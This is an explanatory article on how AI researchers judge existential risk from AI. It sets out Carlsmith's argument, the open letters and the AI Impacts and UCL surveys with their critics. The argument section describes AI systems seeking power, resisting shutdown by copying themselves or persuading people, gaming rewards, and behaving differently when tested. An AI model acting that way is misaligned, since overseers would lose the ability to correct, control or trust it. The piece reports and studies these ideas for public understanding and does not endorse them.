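# How seriously AI researchers take warnings of existential risk, and the case for a more nuanced and cooperative response

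## What are the warnings, and what would it mean to take them seriously?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. It is narrower than catastrophic risk, which covers any very large loss of life or collapse of society, including disasters from which people could recover. Since 2023, some of the best-known scientists in the field and the heads of several companies that build AI have publicly warned that the existential risk is real. Other researchers think the warnings are mistaken, premature or harmful. Part of the disagreement arises because people use the same words to mean different things.

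Artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions differ on which people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard, while *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the most competent humans. A system could meet the first standard without meeting the second, so researchers who disagree about when AGI will arrive may be forecasting different kinds of system. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers and users intend. The fear of catastrophe is largely that superintelligence will arrive before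 anyone has solved this problem.

### The argument for danger

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument into six premises. In plain words they run as follows:

1. Developers become able to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans using an accurate picture of the world.
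2. Such systems are so useful that companies and governments have strong reasons to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to make a system whose goals suit people in every situation than to make one that merely looks well behaved.
4. More money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so some systems with the wrong goals go after these things against people's wishes and do great damage.
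5. People fail to stop them, and nearly all of humanity permanently loses its power over events.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, whether or not everyone dies.

Carlsmith attached the date 2070 to this, and gave damage of more than $1 trillion as an example of the scale of harm he meant in the fourth premise. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, attributes much the same argument to 12 speakers.

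Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probability that all six are true is the product of their conditional probabilities. Giving every premise 60% yields a total of just under 5%, while giving each 80% yields 26%, so modest differences in judgement produce very different totals. Carlsmith's own total rose from about 5% in April 2021 to more than 10% by May 2022, and he called the original figure "highly-unstable".

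The claim about goals needs the most explaining, since telling a machine what to do sounds easy. Engineers start with billions of random numbers, the model's weights, and an automatic process adjusts them repeatedly until the model gives good answers, so nobody writes a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) likens this to giving a plant water and sunlight without knowing much about DNA. Developers then shape the model's conduct by rewarding behaviour that looks right. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. The reward may stand for the wrong thing, and a capable system may collect it in a way nobody intended. Or the system may behave as intended during training, for reasons nobody knows, and behave differently when conditions change.

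The usual comparison is with evolution. Humans who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, so their descendants inherited a taste for sweetness. Those descendants later invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste but provides no energy. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that evolution had no engineer who could stop the process, check how it was going, devise clever tests and change course. That difference is real, but it helps only if the tests work, and Rendall and colleagues point out that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behavior.

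A system can seek power without hating anyone or feeling anything. It needs a goal only in the sense that a chess program has one when it protects its queen because that helps it win. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without any ill will toward ants.

Rendall and colleagues expect a superintelligent system to prevent people from switching it off, because being switched off would defeat almost any goal. It could do this perhaps by spreading copies of itself through the internet or by persuading people to leave it running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts people passively ceding control as a form of loss of control.

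Kraus doubts that a takeover would go smoothly, because intelligence is not the same thing as power, billions of other capable AI agents might exist by then, and cheap models could monitor the memories and messages of stronger ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) formally sets out the related objection that superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had let it through several checkpoints. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, grant it access to weapons of mass destruction and then fail to shut it down. They could intervene at each point, but Rendall and colleagues think that a race between countries or companies would push developers to loosen restraints at exactly such moments.

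So far humanity has not lost control of anything on this scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), systems current in February 2026 posed no immediate risk of it, and the evidence was too thin to tell whether their abilities and tendencies would grow into one. In October, Rendall and colleagues saw evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and cited reports from the summer of 2026 on security incidents, including a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Such incidents make it more plausible that systems will act against their makers' wishes. But the risk is existential only if people could then never regain control, and whether that would happen is still a matter of extrapolation.

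### How the warnings became public

Books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) had made versions of this argument for years. In 2023, more people, and more prominent ones, put their names to a warning than before.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Their reasons included propaganda and job losses alongside the loss of control of civilisation. The Decoder named Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Russell and the language-model critic Gary Marcus among the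 signatories. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, one of computing's highest honours, signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatures.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. It is a single sentence, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a law or a pause. The Center wanted to make such fears easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) lists among the signers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives Sam Altman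 of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

On 16 September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They want an international treaty to shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. Kraus, reviewing the book, finds that their case depends on three unknowns: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, and what governments and companies will do before such a system exists. He thinks their near-certainty is premature, but also that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. A reader can therefore reject the claim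 in the title and still share much of the worry.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Davies (2025) reported that more than 850 public figures had signed at the launch, and the total number of signatories later passed 70,000. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Hinton, Bengio and Russell among them, along with Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. Russell said that the statement was not calling for a ban in the usual sense, and described it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". Staff at AI companies have issued further warnings during 2026.

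### Four ways of taking a risk seriously

People signed these texts for different purposes. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, the one-sentence statement was meant to establish agreement about the risk, while the pause letter demanded a particular policy on a fixed timetable. A signature is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of whether a researcher takes existential risk "seriously", which can mean at least four things.

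The least demanding way to take the warnings seriously is to give the risk a non-negligible probability. The informal name for such an estimate is p(doom). In September 2026 Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected several, including 10–20% from Hinton and 10–25% from Amodei. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thought the danger much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The figures do not all refer to the same event, because some people mean literal extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a number is offering a gut feeling. Surveys gather estimates from many researchers, using more carefully worded questions.

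Ranking the risk above other worries requires a probability and a view of how much is at stake, how soon, whether anyone can do anything about it, and what else is going wrong in the meantime. Carlsmith raised his estimate above 10% in a report that explicitly does not compare work on this danger with work on other issues. Signatories of the 2023 statement put extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not place it above biased software or fraud. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, spoke of confronting future dangers while also grappling with immediate ones such as misinformation.

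Support for policy is a separate matter, and it does not require a high estimate of the risk. Rendall and colleagues argue that even someone who thinks the warnings are probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore them, given the possible harm. Russell has compared ignoring them to driving toward a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol first. A person can also be very worried and still oppose a particular remedy. When the 2025 statement came out, the policy writer Dean Ball and others complained that it gave no detail on how a prohibition would work, and someone with a high p(doom) could make the same complaint.

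Finally, researchers can change their own work by moving into safety research, turning down certain projects or leaving a company. Some chief executives signed the extinction statement while their companies, as AI Frontiers observes, went on racing. They may still have believed the statement, because someone who fears AI can see reasons to build it. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead, partly because a country with a healthy lead can give up some of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reject this with good reason, since the rival may try to catch up and the leader may not care enough about safety to slow down. But a person can sincerely believe a bad argument, so someone's choice of employer is weak evidence of what he or she believes about the risk.

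A researcher can give existential risk a real probability and still not rank it first among her worries about AI. Suppose Teresa, who writes software that reads chest X-rays at a university hospital, is asked in a survey how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and she answers 5%. A month later a colleague asks what worries her most about AI. She mentions tumours that the software misses in patients unlike those in its training data, and a neighbour who lost his savings to a caller with a cloned voice, but not extinction. She hasn't changed her mind about the 5%, but it is a guess about something that may be decades off and that she has no idea how to prevent. The software is missing tumours in this week's scans, and she can fix some of those errors.

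A critic might tell Teresa that she has miscalculated. In a world of 8.3 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means an expected loss of more than 400 million lives, and no fault in radiology comes near that. Teresa could reply that she half made up the 5%, so it can't support that kind of calculation, and that she ranks problems partly by what she can do about them. The critic may have the better argument, but a survey can only record the answers she gives. She would gladly sign a letter asking for outside tests of the most powerful models, then go back to her X-rays the next morning. A newspaper could accurately quote her 5% to show that AI scientists fear extinction, or her remarks to the colleague to show that they have more pressing worries.

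## How likely do AI researchers say a catastrophe is?

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an early survey of AI experts, Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Respondents gave the worst outcome 18% on average, but the answers varied widely between groups. The average was 24% among attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, 18% among attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 6% among members of a Greek association of AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to 100 of the most cited authors in the field, and the 29 who replied gave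 it 8%. Conference attendees supplied 115 of the 170 replies, and Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences, so the overall figure mostly reflects the views of people already drawn to large questions about AI.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group whose lead researcher is Katja Grace, tries to reach a broader population by writing to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 it contacted authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and about a fifth replied. In 2022 it surveyed the same two again, and 738 people replied, or 17% of those contacted. In October 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and offered each respondent $50 or an equivalent donation. It found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future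 of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say that, as far as they know, this was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time.

Each respondent saw a random subset of the questions. Large random groups should hold similar opinions, so if two groups give different answers to differently worded versions of a question, the wording is probably the reason. Researchers call this a framing effect.

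Everyone received a question about long-run impact, modelled on the five outcomes Müller and Bostrom had used. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Near the end of the survey, each person received one of three further questions, none of which assumed that such machines will exist. The basic version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the basic version. The table combines figures from Grace and colleagues and from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress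 in AI* (2023).

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment (basic version) | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

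On the impact question, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. A majority also answered at least 5% on each of the other three questions.

The 10% median is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, and extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by any route. No single respondent made this mistake, since each saw only one version of the question, but the groups contradicted each other. Perhaps naming a cause makes extinction easier to imagine. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, though, as 47% gave at least 10% on the basic version and 51% did on the version about control. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median jumps to 10% once that share passes half, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to double it.

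The gap between the means of 9% and 16.2% is harder to explain, since the people who answered the basic version had also answered the impact question. If anything, the impact question should have produced the higher figure, because "extremely bad" covers extinction and possibly other disasters, and the question is conditional on the arrival of very powerful machines. But respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so they probably assigned less to the worst one.

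The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad impact was 5% in all three rounds of the AI Impacts survey. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. These estimates fell even though ChatGPT and both of the 2023 open letters had come out between the two surveys and respondents now expected powerful machines sooner, so the publicity doesn't seem to have frightened researchers into higher estimates. AI Impacts had also widened its pool, but this probably doesn't explain the fall, because respondents from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

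### Why the mean is three times the median

Suppose ten researchers answer the basic version with 0%, 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median, the middle of the list, is 5%, and the mean is 162 divided by ten, or 16.2%. These answers are invented, but they reproduce both published figures. The two highest answers contribute 120 of the 162 points. If the highest were 20% instead of 80%, the mean would fall to 10.2% and the median would stay at 5%. Answers can be far above 5% but no lower than zero, so a worried minority can raise the mean more than the least worried researchers can lower it.

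Three accurate headlines could describe the same 1,321 answers. "Half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or more" reports the median, "Nearly half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance" reports a share, and "AI researchers' average estimate is 16%" reports the mean. The last is easy to misread as the view of a typical researcher, but only three people in the list of ten put the risk that high. The median and the shares are better guides to what researchers in general think. The mean is useful to someone who has to act on a single number and trusts all the respondents equally, because it reflects how worried the most worried people are.

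These figures summarize the probabilities researchers gave for a catastrophe, but writers have repeatedly treated them as the share of researchers who predict one. Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015) reported Müller and Bostrom's average probability of 18% as a fifth of the experts. If all 170 respondents had answered 18%, the average would have been the same, and all of them would have thought a catastrophe was unlikely. Astral Codex Ten (2021) made a similar mistake with the 2016 survey, reporting that 5% of the experts had predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome.

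Other writers quote the right number but leave out part of the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years, but the question also covered disempowerment that people survive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the 38% who gave at least 10%, and correctly adds that the question assumed the arrival of machines that outperform people at everything. It then uses the figure as evidence of a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant threat, but 38% is a minority and the question did not mention misaligned AI. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, which also leaves out disempowerment that people survive.

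### Hope and fear in the same answers

In the 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of the respondents who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Across all respondents, the average probability was 23% for an extremely good outcome and 9% for an extremely bad one.

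This is not a contradiction. An optimistic patient can agree to an operation because she expects it to cure her, while knowing that one patient in twenty dies during it. She would still want to know what the surgeon was doing to reduce that risk.

Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Many researchers evidently think the public worries for the wrong reasons, even though most see some chance of disaster themselves. Respondents also doubted that AI systems will seek power, which is a central step in the argument for danger. The survey covered eleven traits that some of the most advanced systems might have in 2043, and taking actions to attain power was the only one whose median answer was below an even chance.

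Respondents who gave a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe may not have been picturing a machine that takes over. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information, including deepfakes, drew the most concern, with 86% of respondents calling it substantial or extreme. The share was 73% both for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. These answers don't show which scenario respondents thought would do the most damage, since people can be concerned about something because it would be terrible or because it is almost certain to happen.

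AI Impacts also showed respondents Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. Safety research in that question included work to make AI models easier to interpret and policy work to spread AI's benefits, so the 70% figure doesn't measure support for work on extinction risk specifically.

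### Dates that move with the question

The 2023 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 respondents had. The 2047 date combines answers to two forms of the question. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability within fixed periods, such as 20 years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

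A separate group estimated when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116, almost 70 years after the other group's date for tasks. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do all the tasks should be able to do all the occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap. The second group had thought about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular workers before giving their date, which may have made full automation seem further off.

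The timeline forecasts also depend on statistical choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that producing a single curve involves fitting a continuous distribution to each person's few answers and then combining the distributions, and that both steps require judgement. A forecast of "2047" therefore looks much more certain than the opinions behind it. The medians for catastrophe were more stable, staying between 5% and 10% whichever wording people saw. But all the wordings mentioned extinction, which critics of the survey objected to.

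### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a survey invitation in 2023 after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that he liked some of them, but that many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought people could use almost any answers to such questions to support alarming conclusions.

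The worry about assumptions is reasonable. A researcher might see a 10% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. She would answer 20% to the impact question, although she puts the overall chance of a catastrophe from them at 2%. A headline that left out the condition would overstate her estimate tenfold.

But the objection doesn't explain the survey's main result. The three extinction questions don't include that assumption, and their medians were at least as high as the impact question's. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. That is mostly true, but the one version that named a rough mechanism, loss of control, produced the highest figures.

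Dietterich also doubted that the answers had much value. He thought most respondents were not doing a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their predictions. He would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) similarly complains that p(doom) percentages in general sound scientific and lend authority to claims that have no data behind them.

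Other critics questioned who had answered the survey and who had funded it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She ignored her own invitation, and suspected that people who get less email or have strong views were more likely to reply. AI Impacts receives money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity's survival.

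### AI Impacts' reply

Grace answered the critics in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her main concern was non-response bias, which occurs when people who answer a survey hold different views from people who don't. Self-selection of this kind can distort results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard were asked an adapted version of the basic question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. Differences in wording and timing explain some of the gap, but the views of such an audience can't be used to estimate what AI researchers think.

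AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting mainly people who were already worried about AI risk. Its invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but many of them had probably gone before the third page, where extinction first came up. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace recalculated the results as if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question were among the least worried, and the medians were still 5%.

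She then checked whether people with a strong interest in the subject had skewed the result. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had given the matter little or very little thought, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This is strong evidence against the idea that worried activists produced the result. Respondents who had thought about it more gave a higher median, 9%, but that could be either because thinking about it makes people worried or because worried people think about it more.

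AI Impacts also looked up public information about samples of respondents and non-respondents. Mitchell was partly right, because authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as invited researchers in general. But 59% of those who did take part gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad impact, compared with 58% of all respondents, so a shortage of well-known authors can't have distorted the result much. The difference was larger for people with 20 or more years in their field, of whom 48% gave at least a 5% chance.

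The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%, which is low but not unusual. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, and predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A larger survey of AI researchers led from University College London had a rate of 4%. These comparisons do not show how the 85% of people who did not reply to AI Impacts would have answered.

Suppose one in ten non-respondents stayed away because, like Dietterich, they objected to the whole approach. If these objectors would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents would have answered as the respondents did, about 53% of everyone contacted would still give at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad impact, and the median would not change. If the objectors made up one in six non-respondents, the share would drop to about half, and the median could fall below 5%.

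Grace thinks even one in ten is unlikely, but her evidence is thin. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. That is one in six, but 12 replies are too few to establish a rate. The exact median is therefore less certain than the FAQ suggests. The broader finding is much more secure, because even with that many objectors, a large share of the field would still see a risk of several per cent.

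The reply is weaker against the charge that the questions themselves suggested the danger to respondents. Grace points out that half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. That answers the complaint that the survey was only about doom, but it does not show how people respond when nobody suggests extinction to them. Someone who has hardly thought about the subject, and who spends about 16 minutes on the whole survey, may well form an opinion on extinction only when asked. Teresa's 5%, which she half made up on the spot, would have counted like any other answer.

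An experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) shows that such answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. They gave college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the extinction risk from AI in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked for a percentage. Grace replies that a researcher who believed the risk was tiny but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave figures well above 5%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny probability. She is probably right that most of them did not mean something that small. But nobody has tried the "1 in X" question with these examples on AI researchers, and their answers might drop too.

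Grace says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please the funders. She adds that AI Impacts tried to reduce bias by spending about $100,000 on payments to respondents, which would be strange if it wanted a biased result. The published question wordings are a better safeguard than either argument, since anyone who suspects a question is loaded can read it.

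Grace concedes much of Dietterich's point about accuracy. Individual answers differ so widely that most must be wrong, and she recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. She also admits that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, since some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. She defends asking anyway, partly because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the survey showed that this was false. That finding holds even if the forecasts are inaccurate, but adding more responses to the 2,778 would not establish whether the real risk is 5%.

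### Other surveys and later rounds

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues put the impact question to researchers who had published at the two conferences AI Impacts first surveyed. According to Grace and colleagues, 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, lower than the 5% researchers have given at other times.

Grace and colleagues also describe two surveys that did not ask for a percentage, so their results can't be converted into probabilities. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Such a catastrophe would not necessarily be existential. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, 17% were somewhat or extremely pessimistic about where AI will end up. Both results suggest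 that pessimists are a sizeable minority among researchers. Safety specialists and trained forecasters give different figures.

The latest figures published from the AI Impacts series appear to be those of October 2023, when respondents had seen less than a year of ChatGPT and none of the systems released since. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but was still promising the results "soon" in October 2025. Users of a Manifold prediction market, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), have been betting on whether the median for an extremely bad impact will rise above 5%. In late March 2026 the market's creator said he would extend its deadline because the 2024 results had still not appeared. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers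 questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that finding concerns policy rather than the probability of a catastrophe.

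## What worries AI researchers most when no scenario is suggested?

AI Impacts asked researchers directly how likely extinction was. A team at University College London (UCL) instead asked them an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only about 3% named existential risk. At first sight, this seems to conflict with AI Impacts' finding that a typical researcher puts the risk at 5%.

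### Who answered

No complete list of AI researchers exists, so the UCL team made one from arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. The team collected 43,325 papers on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing, submitted between January 2020 and February 2024 by 165,226 authors. They picked 99,516 of these authors at random, sent each an invitation and two reminders, and offered no payment. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the analysis covers 4,260 people.

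This group is broader than the one AI Impacts surveys, because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. Three quarters of respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI, and 71% had a PhD. They worked in 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China, although the survey was available only in English. Men made up 81% of the sample.

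The open question drew replies from 3,718 of the 4,260. The team tried software that groups texts by topic, but it didn't help, so they sorted the replies by hand. One researcher went through a tenth of them and came up with 65 categories, which the team reduced to 51. A reply that raised several worries could go into up to three categories. The table lists the 16 most common categories.

| Worry | Share of replies | What it covers |
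|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | People deliberately using AI to do harm |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human workers |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding what AI is |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% | Changes to relationships, norms and social structures |
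| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes from AI systems |
| Privacy | 4.0% | AI exposing or exploiting private information |
| Performance | 4.0% | Invented answers and other failures of accuracy |
| Regulation | 4.0% | Too little regulation, too much, or the wrong kind |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
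| Power concentration | 3.9% | A few dominant companies or other actors controlling AI |
| Inequality | 3.8% | Unequal shares of the benefits and harms |
| Black box | 3.8% | Nobody being able to explain how a model reasons |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm |

No single worry dominates. Malicious use, the most common, appears in barely a tenth of the replies, and existential risk ranks sixteenth, mentioned by about 126 people. Nearly a quarter of respondents mentioned at least one problem with how people use AI: malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. One was worried not about a rogue superintelligence but about "how people deploy way more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit". More researchers complained of hype than of existential risk, and one of them objected to people treating AI "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

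### More hopeful than the public, with similar fears

Researchers were mostly positive about AI overall. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. When the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked the British public a similar question in 2023, 28% saw more risks than benefits. Among the public, 36% did not think AI could have any positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

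The two groups agreed much more closely about harms. Respondents in both surveys ticked negative effects on a list, and both groups ticked the same three most often: misinformation (77% of researchers), the use of personal data without consent (65%), and cybercrime (59%). The fourth most common choice was reduced social interaction among researchers and worse customer service among the public. O'Donovan's team surveyed researchers around the world and the ONS surveyed only Britain, so small differences mean little, but researchers based in the UK answered much like the rest.

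Researchers who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks may still want people to discuss the risks. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the team's first report on the survey, found that researchers consider it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

### Researchers who think AGI is inevitable

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, without defining the term or giving a date. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that it is, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who agreed and 1% of those who disagreed, while hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed.

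Chance is very unlikely to produce gaps that large in a sample of this size. But the survey can't show whether believing in AGI makes people worry about extinction, whether worried people read more about AGI and come to believe in it, or whether something else explains both. The believers were also more likely to name privacy (5% against 2%), and it is not obvious why expecting AGI would make people worry about that.

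Doubt that AGI is coming does not seem to explain why so few researchers named existential risk. Half the respondents expected machines powerful enough to cause it, and about 95% of that half still named something else. Many of them may have expected AGI to be a long way off, or to be safe. Either way, O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they infer from the list of worries that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence, because someone can expect superintelligence in 2060 and still worry most about next year's election.

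### Are 97% of researchers unconcerned about extinction?

Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, wrote an essay about the results called *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". The open question cannot support that conclusion, because it allowed each person only one main worry. If all 3,718 people had considered extinction the second most worrying thing about AI, extinction would have scored zero.

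The same survey shows how much an open question can understate concern about a particular harm. When given a list of harms, 77% of researchers selected misinformation, but only 8.8% named it as their biggest worry when answering in their own words. Only 1.1% named the data used to train AI systems, although more than 65% thought companies should either get permission from the creators of text and images or let them opt out. Similarly, only 3.8% named inequality, yet a large majority agreed that they worried about AI harming some members of the public more than others.

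Like AI Impacts' questions on extinction, lists of risks prompt people to express concerns they might never have raised themselves. The open question is a better guide to what comes to mind first, but it is little help in judging how seriously people take everything else.

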